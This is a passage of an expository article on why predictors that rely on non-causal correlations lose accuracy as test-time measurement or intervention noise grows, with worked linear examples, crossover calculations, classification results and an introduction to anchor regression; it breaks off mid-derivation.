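# How predictors that rely on non-causal correlations lose accuracy as test-time noise grows

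## Causal and non-causal predictors, and what it means to perturb a covariate

A predictive model estimates an outcome from other variables, called covariates. For example, a hospital might estimate the chance of sepsis from a patient's temperature and pulse. Some covariates cause the outcome, and others are only correlated with it. The difference hardly matters during training, because any correlation in the data can lower the error. It matters when something disturbs the covariates after training, such as a new instrument or a change of policy. A model that relies on non-causal correlations can then lose accuracy, and the loss depends on the size of the disturbance and which covariate it affects.

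The link between storks and human births is a stock example of a non-causal correlation. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that the number of storks may help to predict the human birth rate, but adding storks would not raise it.

A predictor is usually scored by its risk, the expected error of its predictions (here, squared error). Risk depends on both the predictor and the environment, which is a setting with its own distribution of data, such as a hospital, a year or an experimental condition. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, where the environments of interest include all the countries that have no data in the sample. The worst-case risk of a predictor is its highest risk over a given set of environments. Standard training pools the training data without distinguishing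 between environments and minimises the average error using all the covariates, which in the linear case is ordinary least squares.

Correlations alone do not show which covariates cause the outcome, so researchers use a structural causal model, a set of equations that each produce one variable from its direct causes and a random noise term. The outcome's causal parents are the variables in its equation. Researchers represent an intervention on a variable by changing that variable's equation and leaving the others alone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a chosen value and remove the influence of its usual causes, from soft interventions, which change its equation but keep the same causes. A hard intervention is written do(X = x).

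*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) defines the causal predictor as E[Y | do(C = c)], the average outcome when someone sets the causal parents C to the values c. It uses no other covariates. A non-causal predictor gets some of its accuracy from correlations that are not causal effects on the outcome.

### How a covariate can predict what it does not cause

The covariate may be an effect of the outcome. Lung cancer often causes weight loss, so weight loss helps to predict lung cancer. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe how that link could change. If a health service extended screening to more ages and to people who had never smoked, it would catch some cancers earlier, in patients who were less ill, and the average rate of weight loss among patients would change. Schölkopf and colleagues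 call prediction from effects "anticausal" and say it is widespread in machine learning. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the handwritten image, and a program that reads handwriting infers the intention from the image.

The covariate may instead be a proxy, carrying information about an unrecorded cause. For example, rain slows traffic, so a delivery firm without weather data could still predict delays from the number of wet umbrellas in its lobby, even though the umbrellas don't cause the delays. Zuo and Wang mention laboratory measurements that stand in for a patient's underlying physiological state, and survey answers that stand in for preferences. In both cases, a change in how people measure or report can weaken the link between the proxy and what it stands for.

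A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both a covariate and the outcome. In an example from Barboza and colleagues, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If nobody records severity, a helpful treatment can look useless or even harmful. The correlation between treatment and recovery will also change whenever the mix of patients does, even though the treatment's effect stays the same. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated an extreme case in *When Shift Happens*, where the outcome rose with the covariate within every environment, but a linear regression on that covariate alone, fitted to all the environments together, sloped downwards.

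The last two cases overlap. Rain affects both umbrellas and traffic, so it is a hidden confounder as well as an unrecorded cause. But umbrellas don't affect traffic, whereas the treatment does affect the outcome, and the correlation mixes that effect with the influence of severity.

The choice of data can also create a correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. An image classifier can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, but it will fail on a cow at the beach.

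### A system with one cause and one effect

The simplest useful example has three variables, and it is a special case of one that Arjovsky and colleagues use. A covariate X1 causes the outcome Y, and Y causes a second covariate X2:

- X1 = W
- Y = X1 + U
- X2 = Y + V

The noise terms W, U and V are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor of Y is X1. Its error is U, so its risk is 1.

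Least squares looks for weights a and b that make the error of aX1 + bX2 as small as possible on average. At the best weights the error has no remaining correlation with either covariate. From the equations, X1 has variance 1 and X2 has variance 3; the covariance of X1 with X2 is 1; and the covariances of X1 and X2 with Y are 1 and 2. The two conditions are therefore

- a + b = 1
- a + 3b = 2

and the solution is a = b = 1/2. The least-squares predictor is (X1 + X2)/2. Substituting the equations back in, its error is (U − V)/2, which has variance 0.5. That is half the risk of the causal predictor.

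The average of X1 and X2 predicts Y better than either one because X1 differs from Y by U and X2 differs from Y by V, and these errors are independent and equal in size. The best predictor that uses only the effect is (2/3)X2, and its risk of about 0.67 is lower than that of the best predictor that uses only the cause.

So standard training produces the non-causal predictor here, and more data from the same environment would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The same ordering holds for any linear system. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) note in *Anchor regression* that least squares never does worse than the causal weights on the training distribution, since those weights are among the candidates it searches, but that the error of least squares can be arbitrarily high under interventions.

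The weight on X2 depends on the noise variances, which is a warning sign. Arjovsky and colleagues give W and U the same variance σ² and keep the variance of V at 1. The weight on X2 is then σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 1/2 in the system above and 10/11 when σ² is 10. A regression on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 for any σ².

### Measurement noise and intervention noise

Suppose a predictor uses a thermometer reading to estimate how long an ice cube will last on a table. If the thermometer wrongly reads 23 degrees when the room is at 20, the ice still melts at the 20-degree rate, so the predicted time is too short. If a heater warms the room to 23 degrees, the thermometer gives the same reading, but the ice melts sooner and the prediction is right.

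The faulty thermometer produces measurement noise, which is an error in the recorded value that leaves the true value and its effects unchanged. The heater, if someone turned it up and down at random, would produce intervention noise, which is a random change to the covariate itself that also affects whatever the covariate causes. In the three-variable system, measurement noise on X1 changes the value the predictor receives, but Y still depends on the true X1. Intervention noise on X1 enters the first equation, so it also changes Y and X2.

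In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) define noise interventions in this second sense. The experimenter multiplies a variable's noise term by some factor, or adds a shift to it, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise distinguish measurement error in the covariates from shifts that propagate through the system. In either case, the size of the perturbation is the variance of the added noise or, for a shift in the mean, the squared length of the shift.

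The distinction between adding noise to a variable and adding noise to its recorded value matters for X1 but not for X2. X2 causes nothing in the system, so both kinds of noise give exactly the same data. X1 is a cause, so whether a causal predictor has any protection depends on which kind of noise is added. For example, a causal predictor that uses room temperature still works when the room is heated, but a broken thermometer causes errors in it, as in any other predictor that uses the reading. Measurement changes of this sort are common in medicine. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used where only patients' own, less accurate reports are available.

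Both kinds of noise leave the outcome's own equation unchanged. Sprinkling salt on the ice changes that equation, so the ice melts faster even in the same room with the same working thermometer. Barboza and colleagues call this target drift, and they mention patients who develop resistance to a drug, so that the same dose does less. Knowing the causes doesn't help here, because their effect on the outcome has changed. Target drift can also be hard to recognise. In the three-variable system, Y causes X2, so a new equation for Y also changes the distribution of X2, and an observer who looked only at the inputs might mistake the drift for a change in the inputs alone.

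### Why "covariate shift" often does not apply

In machine learning, covariate shift in its classical sense means that the distribution of the covariates changes after training while the distribution of the outcome given the covariates stays the same. An example is a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones, provided that patients with the same recorded values still face the same risk. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs.

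The second claim fails for many of the perturbations above. When X1 = 0 and X2 = 3, the best estimate of Y in the training environment is 1.5. Adding noise of variance 1 to X2, the effect, makes it less informative about Y, so the best weights move to 2/3 on X1 and 1/3 on X2, and the best estimate for the same inputs falls to 1.

Intervention noise on X1, by contrast, changes how often each value of X1 occurs, but not how Y depends on X1 or how X2 depends on Y, so the weights 1/2 and 1/2 remain the best. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) covers the general case. It derives covariate shift for models that use causes and effects together, assuming that only the distribution of the causes differs between environments.

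For the three-variable system the cases sort as follows.

| Change after training | Y given recorded X1 and X2 | Y given recorded X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention noise on X1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Measurement noise on X1 | Changes | Changes |
| Noise of either kind on X2 | Changes | Unchanged |
| New equation for Y | Changes | Changes |

Only the first row is covariate shift for a model that uses both covariates. In the third row, the causal and non-causal predictors diverge.

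With a hidden confounder, even a clean intervention on a cause can change the distribution of the outcome given that cause. Suppose an unrecorded H affects both X and Y, with X = H + noise and Y = X + H + noise, where H and the noise terms again have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, but the regression of Y on X has a slope of 1.5 because a high X usually comes with a high H. Adding intervention noise of variance 2 to X weakens the association between X and H, and the slope falls to 1.25. Christiansen and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, make the general point that an intervention on X leaves the distribution of Y given both X and H unchanged but may change the distribution of Y given X alone. A shift in H itself can be worse because, as Reddy and colleagues show, it can change the inputs, the outcome and the relation between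 them at once.

Mistaking one kind of change for another leads to the wrong fix. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and try importance weighting, which helps little. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

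### Invariance

The case for causal predictors rests on the econometric idea of autonomy, the degree to which a relationship continues to hold when other parts of the system change. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who took the term from Ragnar Frisch, illustrated it with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). In his example, someone drives on a flat, dry road and measures how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and good enough to drive by, but it has very little autonomy because it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a high degree of autonomy because they describe parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the other parts.

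Peters and colleagues make the idea testable. If environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the outcome, then the distribution of the outcome given all its causal parents is the same in all of them. The proof is short because the interventions don't change the outcome's equation or its noise. Bühlmann remarks that the inference from causes to invariance goes back to Haavelmo, and that the new step was to reverse it, finding causes by searching for sets of covariates given which the outcome's distribution stays the same across environments.

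In yeast, the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in experiments where researchers had knocked out other genes than in undisturbed cells. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, Peters and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions. They look for this pattern because one would expect it if the second gene were a cause of the first, though a test that finds no difference does not prove causation.

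The guarantee holds only if the outcome's equation stays the same and the covariates include all the causal parents, correctly measured. If a parent is missing, the distribution of the outcome given the remaining parents can vary between environments. An invariant predictor can also be inaccurate. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a regression on no covariates is invariant in their example but predicts poorly.

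Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns all the changes that could happen to a system, from its persistence, which concerns only the changes that do happen. He called a relation "confluent" if it combines two or more of a system's basic equations, and observed that such a relation is never more autonomous than those equations. The rule (X1 + X2)/2 is confluent because it depends on the equations for both X2 and Y. But if nothing ever disturbs the equation for X2, the rule will last as long as the causal one and have half the risk.

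## Theory: how error grows with the size of the perturbation

The rule (X1 + X2)/2 starts to lose its advantage once something disturbs the equation for X2. For linear predictors, short calculations give the size of the loss, which depends on whether the noise is measurement noise or intervention noise.

A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the covariates, bᵀX = b1X1 + … + bdXd. To keep the formulas simple, suppose every variable has mean zero during training.

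### The law for measurement noise

Suppose that after training each recorded covariate Xk picks up a random error ξk with mean zero and variance vk, independent of the other errors and of everything else in the system. The predictor now receives X + ξ instead of X, so its error changes from Y − bᵀX to

(Y − bᵀX) − (b1ξ1 + … + bdξd).

Squaring this and taking the average gives the old risk, the variance of the noise part, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the noise is independent of the old error. Therefore

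new risk = old risk + v1b1² + … + vdbd².

Each added term is the noise variance times the squared weight. A weight of 0.1 passes on 1% of the noise variance, and a weight of 2 multiplies it by four. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give this formula in *Anchor regression* and use it to explain why ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, protects against measurement error.

The added risk is proportional to the variance of the noise, and so to the square of its standard deviation. If a thermometer's typical error doubles from 1 degree to 2, the variance rises from 1 to 4 and the added risk quadruples. For a constant offset, the added risk is likewise proportional to the square of the offset.

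The formula changes if the errors are correlated, which can happen when two sensors of the same make drift together. If the same random error enters both readings, the added risk is v(b1 + b2)² instead of v(b1² + b2²). For the rule (X1 + X2)/2, that is v instead of v/2.

The formula also covers only noise that appears after training, because the fitted weights already account for any noise in the training data. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) point out in *Causal Dantzig* that a regression on noisy readings underestimates the effect of an intervention, but that its smaller slope is the best one for predicting from equally noisy readings.

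### The law for intervention noise

To find the effect of intervention noise, let the outcome's equation be Y = βᵀX + U. The vector β holds the causal coefficients, which are the direct effects of the causal parents and zero for every other covariate. In the three-variable system, β = (1, 0). Substituting this equation into the predictor's error gives

Y − bᵀX = U − (b − β)ᵀX.

The error therefore has two parts. One is the outcome's own noise. The other is the covariates, multiplied by the difference between the predictor's weights and the causal coefficients. Squaring and averaging gives

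risk = E[U²] − 2(b − β)ᵀE[XU] + (b − β)ᵀE[XXᵀ](b − β).

Here E[XXᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the covariates, a table of the average product of each pair.

An intervention that leaves the outcome's equation alone does not change the first term. The second term also stays the same, provided that the added noise is uncorrelated with the noise already in the system. X2 does contain U, because it is an effect of Y, but it contains the same amount of U before and after the intervention. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this "inner-product invariance" in *Causal Dantzig* and prove it for interventions that add something to a covariate's equation. Only the third term changes, so if D is the change in the second-moment matrix,

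new risk = old risk + (b − β)ᵀD(b − β).

In *Causal Regularization*, Kania and Wit (2022) state this result for linear systems in which the shifts never act directly on the outcome. When b = β, the error is just U, so the added risk is zero for any D. They note that for any other weights, some sequence of shifts makes the risk grow without limit.

Some shifts do no harm. D depends on which covariate the intervention changes and on what that covariate causes, and the contributions of different covariates can cancel. D can also be negative. If a better instrument halved the variance of V, the noise in X2, the risk of least squares would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, and the causal predictor's risk would stay the same.

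The weights that minimise the added error depend on the type of noise. Error from measurement noise grows with the distance of the weights from zero, whereas error from intervention noise grows with their distance from β. A predictor that ignored every covariate would therefore be unaffected by measurement noise.

The intervention law still holds with hidden confounders, because it requires only that E[XU] stay constant, and E[XU] can be nonzero. In the earlier example with an unrecorded H, X = H + noise and Y = X + H + noise. The causal coefficient is 1, but the regression slope is 1.5. In training, the regression has a risk of 1.5 and the causal predictor a risk of 2. Intervention noise of variance v on X adds v/4 to the regression's risk and nothing to the causal predictor's, so the two risks are equal at v = 2. The regression loses accuracy even though its only covariate is a real cause,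 because part of its weight reflects H. The law does not cover a shift in H, since H is part of U.

### The two laws in the three-variable system

In the system with X1 = W, Y = X1 + U and X2 = Y + V, the causal predictor is X1, with a risk of 1, and least squares gives (X1 + X2)/2, with a risk of 0.5. Least squares halves the causal weight on X1 and puts a weight of 1/2 on X2, which is an effect of Y, so b − β is (−1/2, 1/2).

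Noise on X2 affects no other variable, so D has a single non-zero entry, v, and the expected squared error of least squares rises by (1/2)²v = v/4. The causal predictor's error doesn't change because it ignores X2.

Intervention noise on X1 also reaches Y and X2, so all four entries of D equal v. The two entries of b − β then cancel, and least squares loses no accuracy either. For example, raising X1 by 3 also raises Y and X2 by 3, so the least-squares prediction, which is the average of X1 and X2, rises by 3 as well.

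Measurement noise on X1 follows the other law. It increases the causal predictor's error by v, because that predictor's weight on X1 is 1, and increases the error of least squares, whose weight is 1/2, by v/4.

| Noise of variance v | Predictor | Risk | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, on X2 | Causal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Least squares | 0.5 + v/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
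| Intervention, on X1 | Causal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Least squares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Measurement, on X1 | Causal | 1 + v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| | Least squares | 0.5 + v/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Measurement, on both (independent) | Causal | 1 + v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| | Least squares | 0.5 + v/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Least squares does worse than the causal predictor only when the noise is on X2 alone. When the noise is in the measurement of X1, the causal predictor's error grows four times as much as that of least squares, because the causal predictor has no second source of information. Whether the causal predictor withstands noise better therefore depends on where the noise enters.

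Non-causal predictors can also lose accuracy when someone intervenes on a cause. The best predictor that uses only the effect, (2/3)X2, has a risk of 0.67 before the intervention. For this predictor b − β is (−1, 2/3), so intervention noise on X1 adds v/9 to the risk. The predictor therefore does worse than the causal one once v exceeds 3. Least squares avoids this loss because it combines X1 and X2 in the right proportions.

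### Where the crossover falls

With noise on X2, the advantage of least squares starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 0.25 for each unit of noise variance, so it reaches zero at a variance of 0.5/0.25 = 2.

The same division gives the crossover point for other noise levels. If U has variance σ² and V has variance τ², least squares gives X2 a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²), and the least-squares predictor's advantage over the causal predictor in training is σ⁴/(σ² + τ²). Dividing this advantage by the squared weight gives a crossover point of σ² + τ².

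With σ² = 10 and τ² = 1, as in one of the training environments that Arjovsky and colleagues use, the weight on X2 is 10/11 and the crossover comes at 11. So in this system, relying more heavily on the effect can go with a later crossover. Standard training gives X2 a large weight only when X2 predicts Y much better than X1 does, and it takes more noise to cancel that larger advantage. After the crossover, though, the heavier weight makes the risk rise faster, by about 0.83 instead of 0.25 for each extra unit of variance.

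A predictor can also lose most of its accuracy and still be more accurate than the causal predictor. Suppose that σ² = 1 and that X2 is a very precise indicator of Y, with τ² = 0.01. The risk of least squares is then about 0.01. Adding noise of variance v = 0.1 to X2 raises this risk about elevenfold, to 0.11, but the causal predictor's risk is still 1. Least squares has the lower risk until v reaches 1.01, which is 101 times the variance of the original noise in X2. A steep fall in a model's accuracy under noise therefore doesn't by itself show that a causal model would have done better.

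### Lost information and outdated weights

Adding noise to X2 increases error because X2 becomes less informative and because the predictor's weights still suit the old noise level. Refitting the weights at the new noise level removes the second effect, so any remaining increase in error comes from the first.

After the noise arrives, X1 differs from Y by an error of variance 1 and X2 differs from Y by an error of variance 1 + v. The best combination weights each covariate in inverse proportion to its error variance, which gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + v) and X1 the rest. The resulting risk is

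(1 + v)/(2 + v).

This is 0.5 without added noise, 0.75 at v = 2 and 0.94 at v = 16. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so X2 remains useful, and a predictor with suitable weights on both covariates always beats the causal one here. Least squares falls behind the causal predictor only because its weights no longer suit the noise level.

For the fixed rule, outdated weights account for a share v/(2 + v) of the total increase in risk. At v = 0.1 that is only about 5%, and the rest comes from information the noise has destroyed. The share is half at the crossover point and 89% at v = 16. Refitting would therefore help little against slight noise, but it would prevent most of the damage from heavy noise. Refitting requires an estimate of the new noise level, or fresh data in which the outcome is known.

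### Changes that the intervention law does not cover

The intervention law assumes that the perturbation is added to the covariates, so it does not apply to hard interventions. Suppose someone fixes X2 at 0, its training average. This adds no noise and reduces the variance of X2 to zero, but the least-squares prediction becomes X1/2, half what it should be, and its risk rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The intervention law would wrongly give 0.25 because it omits the change in E[XU] that occurs when X2 no longer depends on U.

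If X2 is fixed at c, the risk of least squares is 1.25 + c²/4. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an environment that sets X2 to a million, where its risk would be about 250 billion. In their example, only the rule that uses X1 alone has a finite worst-case risk.

That finite worst case depends on an assumed limit on the noise in the outcome's own equation. More noise there makes the outcome less predictable from its causes, and its effects become more useful for predicting it. If U gains extra variance v, the causal predictor's risk rises to 1 + v, but the risk of least squares rises only to 0.5 + v/4, because X2 is an effect of Y and so carries part of the new disturbance.

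*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference in a linear predictor's risk between two environments is a quadratic function of its weights. This holds even if no linear system produced the data, as long as the second moments are finite. If the covariates' second moments differ enough between the environments, the function has a single stationary point. The weights at that point equal the causal coefficients if the average outcome given its causal parents is the same linear function in every environment and inner-product invariance also holds.

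In one example, X1 causes Y with a coefficient of 1, Y causes X2, and a hidden confounder affects X1 and Y. The second environment shifts Y as well as both covariates. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the weights that give the most stable risk are about (0.44, −0.92), which rely more on X2, an effect of Y, than on X1, its cause. So a predictor can be stable between two environments without being causal.

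### Classification

A classifier's accuracy can fall only so far, so noise affects it differently. Consider a linear classifier that predicts class +1 when its score bᵀX is positive and class −1 otherwise, with equal numbers in each class. Its margin is the score times the true class (+1 or −1), which is positive when the prediction is right. Suppose the margin follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s in both classes. Independent noise of variance v on a covariate with weight w leaves the mean alone and adds w²v to the variance. The accuracy is then

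Φ(m/√(s² + w²v)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With m = 2, s = 1 and w = 1, accuracy is 97.7% without noise, 84.1% at v = 3, 69.1% at v = 15 and 57.9% at v = 99. It approaches 50% as v grows, because a score that is almost all noise is right about half the time. When the noise is large, doubling its standard deviation roughly halves the classifier's remaining advantage over guessing. A causal classifier that ignored the noisy covariate and was right 84.1% of the time would be more accurate than this one whenever v exceeded 3.

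Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the same relation to noisy copies of a single image. If a linear classifier's boundary is at distance d from the image and the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, the error rate is Φ(−d/σ). For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary only 0.23 from the image. They compared this prediction with several neural networks, using the noise level at which each network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, and most images lay close to the linear relation. The formula may therefore predict networks' error rates fairly well when noise causes few errors, but they did not test it at higher error rates in this comparison.

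Crossovers also depend on the noise being uneven. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) analyses a model in which the noise grows by the same factor in every direction, while the class averages move closer together by a common factor and shift in a random direction. Every linear classifier's ratio of mean margin to standard deviation, which Φ⁻¹ recovers from its accuracy, then falls by nearly the same factor, so the classifier that is more accurate in training tends to remain so. Noise on a single covariate lowers the ratio most for the classifiers that give that covariate the most weight, so the accuracy ranking can change.

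### Accuracy below chance

Random noise brings accuracy down to 50% but no further. A reversed correlation can reduce it further, because the covariate then points to the wrong answer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) explains that flipping the sign of a covariate x with weight w reduces the margin by 2|wx|. The prediction becomes wrong if the covariate had supplied more than half of the margin.

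Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, give a formula for a classifier with one "core" feature, which always agrees with the class, and one "spurious" feature, which usually does. Let m1 and m2 measure how clearly each feature separates the classes, and let τ now be the relative weight on the spurious feature. Accuracy is

Φ((m1 ± τm2)/√(m1 + τ²m2)),

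with a plus sign for cases where the spurious feature agrees with the class and a minus sign where it disagrees. When τm2 is larger than m1, accuracy in the second group is below 50%.

Suppose that m1 = 1, m2 = 4 and τ = 1, which is the best weighting if the two features always agreed in training. The classifier is right in 98.7% of cases where the features agree and 9.0% where they disagree. A classifier that used only the core feature would be right 84.1% of the time in both groups. The non-causal classifier is therefore more accurate overall only if the features agree in more than about 84% of test cases. If they agree in half, its accuracy is about 54%.

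Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. They deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so colour predicted the label better than shape did in training. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but the correlation was reversed in the test environment, where colour matched in only 10%. A network with standard training was right 87.4% of the time in training and 17.1% in the test. A network that saw the same digits in grey was right 73.5% of the time in training and 73.0% in the test.

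In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) used a less artificial task. They trained a network to detect glasses in photographs of faces, after lowering the image quality of the training photographs that showed glasses. The error rate was 2% on new photographs degraded in the same way, and 65% when the photographs without glasses were degraded instead.

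### Arbitrarily large shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also prove a theorem about how bad such failures can become. They divide the features behind an image into core features, whose distribution within each class stays the same, and "style" features, such as brightness or pose, which outside conditions can change. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The image is a function of the core features plus a linear function of the style features.
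- Different style changes have different effects on the image, so that none of them cancel out.
- The style features vary randomly during training, with some probability of taking any value close to zero.
- The classifier is a logistic regression, and its loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

Under these conditions, with probability 1, standard training produces a classifier whose worst-case loss over arbitrarily large style shifts is infinite.

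The proof has two steps. First, if the classifier gives any weight to some style direction, a shift of length t in that direction changes the score in proportion to t. For one sign of t, the margin falls and the loss rises without limit as the shift grows. Second, the classifier does give style some weight, with probability one. If it gave none, the training loss would have to be flat in every style direction at the fitted weights. But the slope in those directions includes an average of random style values, and the probability that this average exactly cancels the rest of the slope is zero.

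The theorem applies even if style is uncorrelated with the class, because chance variation in a finite training set is enough to give style some weight. That weight could be tiny, so we can infer little from the theorem about the danger in practice. If a shift of length 1 changes the score by only 0.001, changing the score by 1 takes a shift of length 1,000. Even for large shifts, logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to the shift's length, whereas squared error grows with the square of the length.

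The result also requires an unbounded loss, so it doesn't apply to the error rate, which can't exceed 100%. If the same large shift applies to both classes, the classifier puts every image in one class and is right half the time. It can get every image wrong only if the shift pushes each class towards the other, which the theorem's set of environments allows.

A second theorem in the same work shows that, to a first approximation, the worst-case loss exceeds the training loss by an amount proportional to the length of the shift, which is the square root of the perturbation size. The loss therefore rises faster at first than under either growth law. The approximation holds only when both the shift and the variation of style in the training data are small.

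The difference arises because random noise is unrelated to the predictor's existing errors, whereas a worst-case shift can make each of them larger. The three-variable system shows how much this matters. Suppose that an adversary who knows Y changes X2 by amounts whose average square is v. The most harmful changes are proportional to the errors that least squares already makes, and they raise its risk to

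(√0.5 + √v/2)².

At v = 0.01, the risk under an adversarial perturbation is 0.573, compared with 0.5025 under random noise of the same size. The crossover point falls from 2 to about 0.34. The adversary gains most when the perturbation is small, because the term v/4 dominates in both cases when v is large.

### Nonlinear models

For a nonlinear predictor, the gradient takes the place of the weights when the noise is small. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) reviews the standard calculation, which approximates the loss near each input by a quadratic function. For squared error and equal noise on every input, the added risk is about the noise variance times the average squared length of the gradient, plus a term that depends on the predictor's curvature. A linear predictor has a constant gradient, b, and no curvature, so the formula reduces to the law for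 measurement noise. A nonlinear model may be sensitive to a covariate in one region and insensitive to it in another, so the same noise can increase error more in some cases than in others.

Large shifts take a model outside the range of its training data, where its behavior depends on its architecture. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) review networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a linear function plus a constant in each. The outermost regions go on forever, so the network keeps applying the same function however far an input moves into one of them. Its squared error under a large shift in a non-causal covariate therefore grows with the square of the distance, as for a linear predictor, unless that function is flat.

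The same behaviour can harm a model that uses only causes. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce x² for inputs between −1 and 4, with an error of at most 0.27 in that range. But suppose that Y = X1² + U and that an intervention raises X1 to 10. The true average of Y is then 100, while the tangent to the curve at X1 = 4 reaches only 64. The equation for Y has not changed, but the model learned only an approximation that was good in the training range. A causal predictor is protected against large interventions only if the function it learned is correct at the values those interventions produce.

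Some networks' error levels off as the noise grows. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often approach a constant, which is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any inputs. In the three-variable system, the best such guess for Y is its mean, with a risk of 2. If a network that relied on X2 behaved this way, its risk would level off near 2, whereas the risk of least squares reaches 4.5 at v = 16 and keeps rising. Noise on X2 could still make the network worse than the causal predictor, whose risk is 1.

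## Theory: which predictor is best for shifts of a given size

Someone who knew how noisy a covariate would become could choose weights for that noise level. The level is usually unknown in advance, though it may have a plausible upper limit. A common approach is then to minimise the worst-case risk over all shifts within that limit. The resulting predictor depends on how large the shifts can be and which variables they can affect.

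### Shifts without a limit

If interventions on the covariates can be arbitrarily strong, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They assumed that the outcome's distribution given some subset of the covariates is the same in every environment, and showed that predicting from that subset is optimal when an adversary picks the test environment. The causal parents are such a subset if nothing intervenes on the outcome.

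In the three-variable system, the causal predictor has a risk of 1 under any intervention on X1 or X2. The adversary can replace X2 with random numbers unrelated to the rest of the system. X2 then carries no information about Y, and no predictor can do better than one that uses only X1. The causal predictor's worst-case risk of 1 is therefore the lowest possible.

This argument requires a broken link, but the link can break without a large shift. Suppose a data-entry fault shuffles the values of X2 among patients. The mean and variance of X2 stay the same, but the risk of least squares rises from 0.5 to 2. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves more generally, including for nonlinear systems, that the causal function is worst-case optimal if at least one possible intervention makes the covariates independent of the hidden influences on the outcome. Randomising the covariates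 in an experiment would do this.

Added noise obscures the relationship between variables but does not remove it, so the size of the shift matters here. For linear predictors, the same work shows that only the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case error if interventions can create unlimited variation in every direction. This agrees with the growth law for intervention noise.

### A limit on the shift: anchor regression

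Real shifts are seldom unlimited, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression for shifts up to a chosen size. The method needs a variable A, the anchor, that comes from outside the system and disturbs it during training. The anchor could be the hospital, experimental batch or time period, and the method doesn't need it after training.

For any weights b, the error Y − bᵀX splits into a part that A predicts linearly and a remainder. If A is a list of hospitals, the part it predicts is the predictor's average error in each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

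(mean square of the remainder) + γ × (mean square of the part that A predicts).

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary risk, so the method is least squares. A larger γ penalises weights whose predictions are too high in some hospitals and too low in others. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, a standard econometric method for estimating causal effects. The limit gives the causal coefficients if A moves the covariates in enough different ways, affects Y only through them, and is unrelated to any hidden confounder.

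The main theorem is that, in a linear system, this penalised risk equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts. These shifts are limited to the directions in which A moved the system during training. In any such direction, the squared shift can be up to γ times the mean squared shift in training, so the shift can be up to √γ times its typical size in training.

One of the original examples shows why. A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and

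- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. After training, a fixed shift t takes the place of A. For a predictor bX, the risk is then

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)²t².

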